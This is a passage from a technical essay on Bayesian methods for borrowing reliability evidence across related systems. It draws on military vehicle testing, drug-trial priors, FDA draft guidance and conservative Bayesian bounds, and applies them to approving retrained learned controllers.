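| Antitank missile | 493 to 1,667 | 0.24 | 1,541 (870 to 2,649) | 0.93 |
| Engineer squad | 170 to 545 | below 0.001 | 608 (344 to 1,043) | 0.04 |
| Mortar carrier | 441 to 4,148 | 0.47 | 1,175 (504 to 2,412) | 0.6 |
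| Reconnaissance | 743 to 22,187 | 0.90 | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) | 0.98 |
| Commander's | 1,525 to 335,495 | 0.998 | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) | above 0.99 |
| Fire support | 414 to 91,082 | 0.67 | 2,114 (994 to 4,247) | 0.97 |
| Medical evacuation | above 657 (one-sided) | 0.86 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) | 0.93 |

The variants with few aborts gained the most precision from pooling. For the fire support vehicle, the upper limit of the interval was 220 times the lower limit before pooling and about four times afterwards. The medical vehicle now has an estimate, but it is wide because the vehicle has no developmental record and the estimate depends heavily on the other seven variants. The infantry carrier already had 35 operational aborts, and its interval became slightly wider in relative terms.

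Dickinson and colleagues conclude that the combined estimates are more accurate as well as more precise. The intervals for the sparsely tested variants are narrower, but accuracy is harder to judge because the study has no later field record to compare the estimates with.

The priors for *a* and *b* were Gamma(0.001, 0.001), chosen to be vague. In a gamma population the standard deviation is 1/√*a* times the mean, so the prior on *a* implies an inverse-gamma prior on the squared relative spread, the kind of default Gelman advises against. It probably did little harm here because the engineer squad vehicle was so much worse than the others that the data ruled out a spread near zero.

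### Why the infantry carrier's estimate rose

The infantry carrier's approval probability rose from 0.16 to 0.90, mostly because the Weibull model replaced the exponential. Pooling should have changed its estimate least, because the carrier had the most operational data.

A calculation from the published totals separates the two effects. It keeps the exponential model, gives each variant its own failure rate, and multiplies all the rates in operational tests by a single ratio *r*. The best-fitting *r* is about 1.58. The infantry carrier had 74 aborts in 61,623 developmental miles and 29,982 operational miles, so its estimated distance per abort is (61,623 + 1.58 × 29,982) / 74, or about 1,470 miles, in developmental tests. Dividing by 1.58 gives about 930 miles in operational tests. The carrier's approval probability is about 0.3. Borrowing from the developmental tests raises the operational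 estimate a little, but not past the requirement.

The fitted Weibull shape was 0.74, so the failure rate falls as a vehicle gets further from its last failure. Each stretch of driving ended with an abort or with the end of the test, and the average stretch was 1,348 miles in developmental tests but only 556 in operational ones. If the risk is highest early, short stretches produce many aborts per mile even in a vehicle that would otherwise go a long way. Under the Weibull model, the short stretches therefore account for some of the operational aborts, and the harder conditions account for fewer. The model estimates a drop of 17% between phases, compared with 37% from the exponential calculation.

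Dickinson and colleagues had reason to prefer the Weibull, which fitted a plot of all the data better. But the National Academies panel had warned that mixing groups with different constant failure rates can make the failure rate appear to fall. The fitted model allows for differences between variants and phases, so those cannot fully explain the apparent fall. Differences between individual vehicles of the same variant could still explain it. Nine aborts also had a recorded distance of zero, because mechanics found them while repairing something else, and the team had to fill in plausible distances. The decision whether to approve the infantry carrier depends on which explanation is right.

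### One factor for every variant

The model also assumes that operational testing multiplied every variant's distance between aborts by the same δ. In terms of the earlier model for controllers and environments, it has a controller effect and an environment effect but no interaction. The raw results look less uniform. The infantry, antitank and engineer vehicles, which had 60 of the 68 operational aborts, averaged 40% to 54% of their developmental distances between aborts. The four other variants that ran in both phases went farther between aborts in operational tests than in developmental ones, but they had only eight operational aborts in total.

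A chi-squared test of the counts against a common ratio gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. This is weak evidence that the phases affected variants differently, and the panel points out that such tests usually detect only large differences in small samples. If the engineer vehicle is unusually sensitive to rough use, a common factor overstates its reliability. The hierarchical estimate of 608 miles is more than twice what the vehicle achieved in operational tests.

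The panel suggests using a constant ratio, but would like evidence from earlier systems that it is constant. If rough ground and careless driving overload the same parts twice as often in operational tests, a ratio of 2 makes physical sense. The panel's example is a ball bearing, which can wear out slowly or break when a wheel hits a kerb. Inspecting the failed part can show which happened, and so whether the ratio should apply.

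Analysts can also restrict the direction of the change. In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman give the Stryker a factor that can only lower reliability in operational tests. The 2014 model gave an improvement a probability of 17%. Ruling out an improvement is cautious and supported by experience. Dickinson and colleagues report that vehicle programmes typically lose 20% to 50% of their reliability at this stage.

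Other methods combine the phases by giving the developmental results less weight. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe a comparison of three methods on the Stryker data: the hierarchical model, a fixed reduction in weight, and a reduction estimated from the data. They note that analysts must refit the whole hierarchical model whenever new results arrive, while estimating the reduction from the data requires fewer assumptions from the analyst but much more computation.

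Giving developmental data less weight does not correct for a systematic difference between developmental and operational tests. For the infantry carrier, combining the two phases at full weight gives 1,238 miles per abort, and counting the developmental miles and aborts at half weight still gives 1,115. Both figures exceed the requirement, while the operational tests alone gave 857. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) tests how each method's assumptions affect the Stryker estimates. It concludes that combining the phases is promising, but that the results are defensible only if the assumptions are.

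### A separate rate for each kind of failure

When variants share a part, evidence about that part from one variant can inform estimates for the others. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Common Components Across Multiple System Configurations* (Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues, 2015) builds such a model for a different programme, the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, which was meant to replace the Humvee. Eight prototypes went through three phases of developmental testing, with repairs and design changes between phases. Testers assigned every failure to one of 26 failure modes, such as brakes or steering.

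For vehicle *i* and failure mode *j*, the failure rates in the three phases are

λᵢⱼ, then λᵢⱼ(1 − ρ₁ⱼ), then λᵢⱼ(1 − ρ₁ⱼ)(1 − ρ₂ⱼ).

Here ρ₁ⱼ and ρ₂ⱼ are the shares of mode *j*'s failures that the first and second rounds of changes remove. If brakes fail once per 2,000 miles and the first round removes half of the failures, they then fail once per 4,000 miles. If the second round removes a fifth of the remaining failures, they fail once per 5,000 miles. For parts common to all vehicles, a single λⱼ replaces the separate rates. The other rates are drawn from a shared gamma distribution. A vehicle's failure rate is the sum of the rates for its modes.

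The prototypes had 1,321 failures of essential parts, of which only 91 were serious enough to end a mission. Using all 1,321 gives the model much more data, although the 2,400-mile requirement applies only to mission-ending failures. The usual method would divide the total mileage by the 91 mission-ending failures, which is complete pooling across vehicles and failure modes.

TRACS, an older system that the British defence company QinetiQ used to assess military vehicles, works in a similar way. *Comment* (2007), a response to a paper on expert judgement in engineering, describes how TRACS estimates failure rates for families of components with a hierarchical model, combines them into a figure for the whole vehicle, and updates that figure with test results. Gilman, Fronczyk and Wilson later presented a model based on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle in the journal article *Bayesian modeling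 and test planning for multiphase reliability assessment* (2019).

The model for the newer vehicle assumes that changes never make anything worse, because each ρ lies between 0 and 1. Its uniform priors on ρ are also informative about the overall reduction in failures. If all 26 modes contribute equally to a vehicle's failures and their priors are independent, the share of failures removed by one round of changes has a prior mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 5.7 percentage points. Before any results from the second phase, the model therefore assigns about 95% probability to a reduction of between 39% and 61%.

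Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman apply the same type of model to an invented family of four vehicles. The model shows improvement in all four, while separate analyses show it in only two. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions guarantee this improvement and recommend checking how much the results depend on them. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle results cannot independently confirm the size of the gains, because the published failure data were altered to protect commercial secrets.

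The 2015 study also used the model to plan an operational test for one shared part, the automatic fire extinguisher. Under the plan, if the part passes, the posterior probability that it falls short of its requirement is at most 10%. With one failure allowed, the test takes 2,940 miles, compared with 7,780 for a conventional test of a 2,000-mile requirement. The conventional test also has a 10% limit, but it applies to the chance that a part exactly at the requirement would pass.

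The saving may be overstated because the formula appears to contain an error. It multiplies the failure rate by a factor θ, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, to allow for a 10% to 30% loss of reliability in operational use. That would instead make the extinguisher three to ten times more reliable in operational use. Dividing the rate by 1 − θ would give the intended loss. If the calculation followed the printed formula, 2,940 miles is not enough testing.

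### What a learned controller shares with its variants

The panel did not recommend combining all military test results this freely. It considered results on suitability, which includes reliability, maintenance and transport, comparatively easy to combine. If a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport aircraft during a training exercise, it will also fit during an operational test. Combat effectiveness and survival depend much more on the situation. A raid in training can differ from one in an operational test in so many ways that their results are hard to combine, and the panel expected that combining them would require specialised models and simulations.

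A learned controller's success rate has more in common with combat effectiveness. Whether a robot picks up a mug depends on the mug, the light and the other objects on the table, and a policy can handle one scene well and fail in a slightly different one. The Stryker studies are therefore a better precedent for pooling data on a robot's motor failures than on its policy's mistakes.

Shared parts also justify pooling evidence across vehicle variants, whereas shared training may not justify pooling it across controllers. Wilson and Fronczyk argue that vehicles with a common chassis or common parts provide evidence about one another's failure rates. A new mine plough can put extra strain on the engineer vehicle's axles, but it has little effect on the radio. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, and so alter the controller's behaviour in conditions where the developers didn't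 intend any change. PPO-8M, for example, had a million more training steps than PPO-7M but landed successfully less often. If two controllers share a camera, analysts can still pool evidence about how often it fails. If the controllers also share a perception network that nobody has retrained, its errors may be comparable too, provided that both controllers encounter similar scenes.

Testing several variants in both phases is easier to copy. Paired runs of several controllers in simulation and on the real robot would show whether the shift is similar for all of them. An analyst could then apply the estimated shift to a controller that has run only in simulation, adding uncertainty for an interaction that the Stryker model left out.

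The failure-mode model must treat changes between versions differently. One option is to multiply each mode's rate by exp(*g*ⱼ), where *g*ⱼ has a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The model then allows for retraining that makes some failures more common, and the results for all modes help estimate retraining's usual effect. The model must also allow for failures that nobody has seen yet, which Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues left to future work even for vehicles. Minor failures such as a slipping grip could supply extra data, as minor failures did for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, but a retrained policy may slip less often and still drop the mug more often when it slips.

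## Making borrowed evidence count for less

A developer who has just retrained a controller may have hundreds of runs of earlier versions and very few of the new one. Ignoring the old runs wastes evidence, but counting them in full assumes that retraining changed nothing. A compromise is to discount the borrowed runs, so that each counts for less than a run of the new controller. A hierarchical model already does this through the between-group spread, τ, but with only a few groups, the estimate of τ depends largely on its prior. Statisticians have therefore developed methods that control the discount more directly.

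Fixed discounting sets the amount of borrowing before anyone sees the new results. Data-dependent discounting borrows more when the new results resemble the old ones and less when they differ. It is meant to limit the damage when the prior and the data conflict, meaning that the new results would be very surprising if the prior were right. For example, 26 successes in 30 runs conflict with a prior concentrated around 99%.

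Most of these methods come from drug trials, where companies use data from patients in earlier studies to recruit fewer new ones. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods. Example B shows how they would work for a controller. Four siblings have each succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, and a new variant must show 95% reliability with an approval probability of 0.95. Without its siblings' results, the variant needs 58 failure-free runs.

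### A fixed weight on the old runs

Ibrahim and Chen introduced the power prior in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1:

prior(*p*) ∝ L(*p* | old data)^α × initial prior(*p*).

At α = 0 the old data have no effect, and at α = 1 they count in full. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the version for success counts. If the initial prior is uniform and the old data contain *s*₀ successes and *f*₀ failures, the power prior is Beta(α*s*₀ + 1, α*f*₀ + 1), so each old run counts as a fraction α of a new one.

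The effective sample size of borrowed evidence is the number of runs of the target controller to which it is equivalent. A weight of 0.1 on the siblings' 400 runs gives an effective sample size of 40. (Bennett and colleagues also count the two parameters of the initial prior, which would make it 42.)

The siblings' 396 successes and 4 failures become 39.6 successes and 0.4 failures, so the prior is Beta(40.6, 1.4). The variant's approval probability is 0.78 before its first run, 0.945 after 30 clean runs, and reaches 0.95 after 32. Borrowing saves 26 runs rather than 40 because the siblings' failures count too. Forty borrowed runs without failures would have reduced the requirement to 18.

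The weight is hard to justify. At 0.25, the prior is Beta(100, 2), which gives an approval probability of 0.964 before the variant has run. Any weight above about 0.22 also allows approval with no new runs, so an approver who wants to see some needs a lower weight.

A fixed weight also becomes more generous as the siblings accumulate runs. *ANPP* (2024), a paper on borrowing from several old datasets, notes that Chen and Ibrahim related α to the variance in a hierarchical model. For normal measurements the relation is easy to derive. Suppose *J* siblings each have measurement variance σ², and the population mean has a flat prior. The hierarchical model predicts a new variant with variance τ² + (τ² + σ²)/*J*, while the power prior has variance σ²/(α*J*). The two are equal when

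α = σ²/[σ² + (*J* + 1)τ²].

On the log-odds scale, 99 successes and 1 failure give a variance of roughly 1/99 + 1/1, or 1.01. With four such siblings, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of about 1.35. If each sibling had 1,000 runs at the same success rate, the same τ would correspond to a weight of about 0.011. A developer who kept the weight at 0.1 would credit the variant with 400 runs, enough to approve it untested. An approver should therefore limit the effective sample size as well as the weight.

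### Estimating the weight from the results

Analysts can avoid choosing α by giving it a prior and letting the results update it. The formula then needs a scaling factor that depends on α, and the method with this factor is called the normalized power prior. Chen and colleagues explain that without the factor, a prior on α that looks neutral can favour particular values.

For Example B, with a uniform prior on α, the average weight starts at 0.5. Under the formula in Bennett and colleagues' paper, it rises only to about 0.54 if all 30 of the variant's runs succeed, but falls to about 0.15 if 26 succeed. Even a weight of 0.15 credits the variant with 60 borrowed runs, twice as many as its own.

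More data would not solve the problem. If two normal measurements agree exactly and the new one becomes very precise, the posterior for the weight α becomes proportional to √α, with a mean of only 0.6. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that for a wide class of regression models the weight does not settle at one even when old and new data are fully compatible, and that it eventually goes to zero if there is any real discrepancy. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) illustrates the compatible case with two estimates of a treatment effect, 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06. The posterior for the weight was almost the same as the best the model could produce.

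The commensurate prior, which Hobbs and colleagues developed, instead allows the old and new reliabilities to differ. If θ₀ is the old controller's log-odds of success and θ the new one's, then

θ ~ Normal(θ₀, 1/ν).

The precision ν measures how closely θ and θ₀ are expected to agree, and it has its own prior. A large ν pulls θ strongly towards θ₀. The structure resembles partial pooling, except that the centre is the old controller's value rather than a population mean.

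The prior on ν matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe a default that mixes two components. One concentrates ν near 200, for heavy borrowing, and the other spreads it roughly evenly between 0 and 3, for little borrowing. A precision of 200 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07, and a precision of 3 to 0.58. In Example B, a spread of 0.5 between variants was small enough to approve the new one without running it, so part of the range intended for little borrowing would still allow substantial borrowing for a controller. Chen and colleagues advise users to reconsider these defaults for each problem.

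Bennett and colleagues point out that when one model estimates both reliabilities, the new results also pull the old estimate towards them. The two estimates then look more alike, which increases the borrowing. Analysts can prevent this by letting information pass from the old data to the new estimate but not back.

### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

Schmidli and colleagues proposed a different safeguard in 2014. Their prior is a mixture of an informative distribution based on earlier studies and a vague one:

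prior(*p*) = ω × informative(*p*) + (1 − ω) × vague(*p*).

In *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2019) use a hierarchical model's prediction for a new study as the informative part of the mixture. They interpret 1 − ω, the weight on the other part, as the probability that the old information is irrelevant to the new study. Equal weights therefore mean even odds that the evidence from the siblings is relevant to the new variant.

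A single Beta prior always produces a compromise between old and new results, however much they disagree. A mixture can largely abandon the old results, because its weight also changes. If *m*ᵢ and *m*ᵥ are the probabilities that the informative and vague parts gave to the observed result, the updated weight is

ω*m*ᵢ/[ω*m*ᵢ + (1 − ω)*m*ᵥ].

For Example B, a simple choice for the informative part is Beta(397, 5), which counts all the siblings' runs in full, and the vague part can be the uniform prior. The uniform prior gives every possible number of successes in 30 runs the same probability, 1/31 or 0.032. The informative part gives 30 successes a probability of 0.696, about 22 times as much, so observing 30 successes raises the siblings' weight from 0.5 to 0.96. It gives 26 successes a probability of 0.001, so observing 26 lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.03.

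| New variant's successes in 30 runs | Weight on the siblings in the equal mixture | Approval probability, equal mixture | Approval probability, power prior with weight 0.1 | Approval probability, own runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.991 | 0.945 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 27 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.047 | 0.22 | 0.018 |

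With four failures, the mixture gives an approval probability of 0.047, which is low enough to reject the variant. The power prior gives 0.22, and complete pooling still gives more than 0.999. The mixture handles two failures less well. The variant has then succeeded in only 93% of its runs, yet the weight on its siblings rises from 0.5 to 0.61. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its probability over every success rate from 0% to 100%, so it gives 28 successes an even lower probability than the siblings' data do.

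The mixture also allows early approval. Its approval probability is 0.52 before the first run and passes 0.95 after 11 clean runs. A variant with a true reliability of 90% would complete 11 clean runs about 31% of the time. One remedy is to apply both kinds of discounting. For example, if the siblings' runs have a weight of 0.1 within the informative part, the equal mixture requires 36 clean runs.

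The width of the vague part also affects the result. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) compares an almost flat distribution (variance 10¹⁰⁰) with one that carries as much information as a single observation. A wider distribution gives less probability to any particular result, so it loses weight to the informative part and is less cautious than it might seem. Suppose the vague part for Example B is normal on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 100. After 26 successes in 30 runs, the siblings' weight is still 0.46, and the approval probability is 0.49 instead of 0.047.

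With only one new variant, putting a prior on the weight ω doesn't help, because the posterior for the variant's reliability depends only on that prior's mean. A prior with mean 0.5 gives the same posterior as fixing ω at 0.5.

### Effective sample size in practice

A drug trial shows how severe the discount can be. Novartis tested secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and used eight earlier trials to predict how patients on placebo would do. The trials in Weber and colleagues' table add up to 513 patients, although their text says 533. The hierarchical model reduced this evidence to a Beta(11, 32) prior, whose parameters add up to 43. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that this sum is the usual effective sample size in this setting. Each earlier patient therefore counted for about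 8% of a new one.

Even so, the trial gave placebo to only six new patients, so the borrowed evidence outweighed the new placebo evidence by seven to one. One of the six responded, in line with the prior. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) considers a hypothetical result in which four responded. The original prior would then have given an estimated response rate of 31%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 44%, even though two-thirds of the new patients had responded. The probability of that result was 0.043 under the original prior and 0.143 under a uniform prior. An equal mixture of the two priors would have lowered the weight on the old trials from 0.5 to 0.23, so they would still have had some influence despite the large difference in response rates.

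A single effective sample size can mislead when the prior is a mixture. A common way to calculate it is to find the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance and add its two parameters. By this method, the equal mixture in Example B is worth less than one run before testing starts, yet it reduces the clean runs needed from 58 to 11. After 30 clean runs, the posterior's effective sample size is about 148, of which the siblings contribute 118. If only 26 of the 30 runs succeed, the siblings contribute nothing. An approver therefore needs the effective sample size for a range of possible results, not only for the prior. Bennett and colleagues also warn that different ways of calculating it give different answers.

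### Groups that may not belong

The methods so far single out one new controller. Sometimes any of several groups might be the odd one out, such as one city among ten. The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, which Neuenschwander and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives each group its own chance of not belonging:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability ωⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(*m*ⱼ, *v*ⱼ) with probability 1 − ωⱼ.

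The first line is ordinary partial pooling. A group that doesn't belong has a separate prior with a fixed mean *m*ⱼ and variance *v*ⱼ. The model averages over both possibilities for every group.

*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) examines EXNEX for trials that test one drug on several cancers with the same mutation. Some groups in these trials are tiny, such as the seven patients with one type of thyroid cancer in a trial of vemurafenib. The usual choice is ωⱼ = 0.5 for every group, but Daniells and colleagues expect this to let an unusual group borrow too much from the others.

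In the earlier example of ten cities, the icy city's 28 successes in 30 runs gave an approval probability of 0.20 on their own and about 0.75 with pooling. A rough version of EXNEX treats the fitted population as known and uses a uniform prior for a city that doesn't belong to it. The icy city's results then lower the chance that it belongs only from 0.5 to 0.45, and its approval probability is about 0.45. That is much better than 0.75, but mainly because the analyst started with even odds that the city belonged.

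Daniells and colleagues propose setting ωⱼ according to how similar the groups' results are, and excluding any group whose observed rate differs from every other group's by more than a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 5 percentage points would exclude the icy city, since the others had no failures. Chu and Yuan's earlier method calculates the spread directly from a chi-squared test of whether the groups differ. As originally tuned, it almost stops borrowing for every group when one differs. That is safe for the icy city, but it also keeps the nine dry cities from borrowing much from one another.

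### Correcting for a known direction

As with the Stryker's developmental tests, giving old results less weight doesn't correct for a systematic difference. An explicit bias term, like the δ for simulators, can do so if its prior has a mean other than zero:

θ = θ₀ + δ, with δ ~ Normal(*d*, *s*²).

Here *d* is the expected change in log-odds and *s* is the uncertainty about it. If both the siblings' evidence and δ are roughly normal, *s* is 1, and no change is expected, the new variant's approval probability before any runs is about 0.93. That probability drops to about 0.72 if earlier retrainings suggest an average loss of 1 in log-odds, which would turn 99% into 97.3%. Evidence for *d* is hard to find because it has to come from earlier pairs of versions tested under the same conditions.

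Some differences are easier to handle by choosing which old runs to borrow. Suppose the siblings flew mostly in calm air and the new variant will fly mostly in gusts. Testers can match each new run to old runs with similar wind and starting position, and discard the rest. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of matching for patients, but they still discount the matched data because matching covers only recorded characteristics. Standards of care, for example, may have improved since the old trial. Retraining a controller is a similar change, and matching on wind doesn't correct for it.

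Another method, the latent exchangeability prior, estimates how likely each old observation is to belong with the new data. This is attractive when only some of the old runs are relevant. But Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which the benefit disappeared as irrelevant observations were added to a fixed number of relevant ones.

### Why a small sample rarely reveals conflict

Data-dependent discounting can respond to a difference only if the new results show it. Here, a number of failures counts as conflict if the siblings' Beta(397, 5) distribution gives that many or more a probability below 5%. The table gives the smallest such number and the chance that a variant below the 95% requirement would fail at least that many times.

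| Runs of the new variant | Failures that reveal conflict | Chance of revealing it if true reliability is 94% | Chance if true reliability is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12% | 26% |
| 30 | 3 | 27% | 59% |
| 100 | 5 | 72% | 98% |

With ten runs, a variant that succeeds 90% of the time usually looks compatible with siblings that succeed 99% of the time. With 100 runs the conflict is almost certain to show, but by then an approver can judge the variant on its own runs. Data-dependent discounting therefore gives the least protection when a variant has few runs, which is when borrowing is most wanted.

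Methods that borrow in full until they detect a conflict are especially vulnerable. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a mixture that adds only as much of the vague part as is needed to remove a detected conflict. In Example B, two failures in 30 runs would not trigger a one-sided 5% test, because two or more failures have a probability of 5.9% under the siblings' distribution. The siblings would then count in full, and the variant would have an approval probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.20 from its own runs alone.

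Bennett and colleagues propose a weight that is easier to explain. It is the estimated probability that the old and new success rates differ by less than a chosen margin. They illustrate it with response rates around 65%, but it does not work for a controller that has not yet failed. Their formula estimates the sampling variance as *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, where *p̂* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of runs, and this is zero when *p̂* is 1. With a margin of 4 percentage points, one successful run of the new variant would give the siblings' 400 runs practically full weight.

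Research on drug trials has found the same weakness. In one comparison from *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025), a data-dependent method tolerated conflict over a wider range of true values when the new sample was smaller. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) finds that existing methods work well for some sizes of conflict and poorly for others. It concludes that analysts should choose a method based on what they already know about the likely size of the conflict, not on the new data.

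For a controller, that knowledge could come from how much earlier retrainings changed reliability. Without it, a low limit on the effective sample size of the borrowed evidence and a minimum number of new runs are safer than relying on the data to reveal a problem. These measures can still allow false approvals, but they ensure that the new controller's own results affect the decision.

### What the FDA asks of borrowed evidence

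The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance appears to be the most detailed regulatory text on borrowed evidence. The agency wrote it for drugs and has no authority over learned controllers, but most of its requests are easy to adapt to them.

A company that wants to borrow evidence must explain why it is relevant and why a study without borrowing is not feasible. Relevance depends on whether the old and new studies had similar patients, treatment conditions and outcomes, measured those outcomes in the same way, and took place recently enough. The agency generally wants records for individual patients so it can check these points and adjust for differences. The equivalent for a controller would be a log of every run, with the software version, hardware, operating conditions and definition of success.

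The company must fix in advance both its criteria for selecting studies and how it will build the prior. The FDA suggests that it sometimes helps to choose the method of borrowing before seeing those studies' results. The company must also consider unfavourable evidence, list the sources it left out, and explain why. A developer following these rules would report every sibling it had tested, including those that crashed.

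The FDA illustrates discounting with a drug already tested in adults. Without a discount, the adult results alone would typically meet the criterion for success in children, and could overwhelm the results of a new trial in children. The FDA considers it more reasonable to centre the prior on a benefit similar to that in adults but make the prior more uncertain. By this standard, a power prior in Example B would need a weight below about 0.22, because at any higher weight the old data alone would be enough to approve the new variant.

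The guidance doesn't require a particular method. It says that fixed discounting is simpler, and that data-dependent methods offer protection against conflict but require more choices. Companies should simulate how the analysis behaves under plausible degrees of conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. They should report the effective sample size across the plausible range of results, and recalculate it after the trial if the discount depends on the data. They should also show how the conclusions change with more or less borrowing.

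In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, which prevents repeated gut infections by transplanting bacteria. The supporting analysis combined the main trial with evidence borrowed from an earlier, smaller one.

Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that industry groups broadly welcomed the FDA's draft guidance but objected to parts of it. The drug makers' association PhRMA and the biotechnology group BIO said the demands for justification and documentation could discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. PhRMA wanted lighter requirements for priors that borrow nothing, which seems fair because there is much less to check. Both groups also wanted the FDA to say clearly that the methods are not mainly for childhood and rare diseases. BIO argued that formally combining relevant evidence may be more efficient than requiring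 several separate trials. The Duke-Margolis Institute, a health policy centre, noted that companies cannot always provide raw data or the algorithms they used.

The American Academy of Pediatrics asked that borrowing from adult results take account of children's age and development instead of treating all children as one group, because those results may be a good guide for a teenager but a poor one for a small child. The same concern applies to a controller when some of its new operating conditions are much closer than others to the old ones.

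Al-Faruque reported on these comments in March 2026, and the guidance does not appear to have been finalized by early October. The draft is not binding, even on drug companies.

The argument for relevance is the hardest part to transfer. FDA reviewers accepted adult evidence for two diabetes drugs because type 2 diabetes has a similar underlying biology in children, even though it progresses differently. A developer who wants to borrow runs from before retraining needs a comparable reason to expect that safety-relevant behaviour has stayed the same.

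## Worst-case bounds when prior knowledge is partial

All the methods so far need a complete prior distribution, which approvers can rarely justify. In Example B, part of the new variant's gain came from the shape of the population distribution, which the approver chose without evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports and considers every prior consistent with them. The result is the lowest approval probability that any of those priors gives after the test runs. The approach goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

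### One belief about one controller

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to autonomous vehicles. Let *x* be the probability that a run fails and *b* the highest acceptable value of *x*. The assessor states one belief, which is that *x* meets a stricter engineering goal ε with probability *q*. Infinitely many priors satisfy this. After *n* runs without a failure, the most pessimistic of them has only two points:

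- It puts probability *q* at exactly ε, because among the values that meet the goal, ε makes a clean record least likely.
- It puts the remaining 1 − *q* just above *b*, because among the unacceptable values, that one makes a clean record most likely.

Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the controller is acceptable:

*q*/(1 − *q*) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − *b*)]ⁿ.

Suppose the requirement is 95% reliability, so *b* is 0.05, and the assessor is 80% confident that the controller meets a goal of 99%, so ε is 0.01. The lower bound on the approval probability passes 0.95 after 38 clean runs, compared with 58 under a uniform prior. An assessor who is only 50% confident needs 72. No number of clean runs can support a claim stricter than the 99% goal, because the stated belief does not specify how the probability is spread below ε.

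If *x* could be zero, every acceptable controller would be perfect under the worst prior, and a single failure would permanently reduce the bound to zero. The assessor therefore has to set a lower limit on *x*. With a limit of 0.001 and 80% confidence in the goal, a controller that fails once needs 110 runs in all, compared with 92 under the uniform prior.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND study used frequentist statistics to calculate that an autonomous vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million miles. With 10% confidence, it requires 476 million. In an example with 43 fatalities and a slightly stricter bound, conservative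 Bayesian inference requires 79 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

Most of the saving therefore comes from *q*. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that met their goals. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The assessor has much less evidence for a learned policy with no such subsystem.

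### When the vehicle or the city changes

Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this wastes relevant evidence, since small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do. It is hard to decide how much the old evidence should count.

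With only two versions, a hierarchical model's estimate of the spread between them depends almost entirely on its prior. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes a related problem with building a complete prior from an old system's data. More data on the old system make the estimate move more slowly towards the new system's true failure rate. The paper recommends modelling the expected change directly, and warns that uncertainty about the change will often outweigh what the old data show.

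Conservative Bayesian inference makes the change a stated belief. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied a system whose replacement is thought to be better. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles a vehicle must drive after a software update or a move to a new city, given a clean record from before. They call the old situation A and the new one B. The assessor states two beliefs:

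1. With probability *q*, the failure probability in A is at most ε.
2. With probability φ, the failure probability in B is no higher than in A.

For the 95% requirement, take ε = 0.01, *q* = 0.8 and φ = 0.9. The worst prior has three points. It puts probability 0.7 on both versions failing in 1% of runs, 0.2 on both failing in just over 5%, and 0.1 on the old version never failing while the new one fails in just over 5%. The table shows how many clean runs the new version then needs for a bound of 0.95, calculated from the formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper with a lower limit of zero on the failure probability.

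| Clean runs of the old version | Clean runs the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 |
| 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 49 |
| 400 | 122 |

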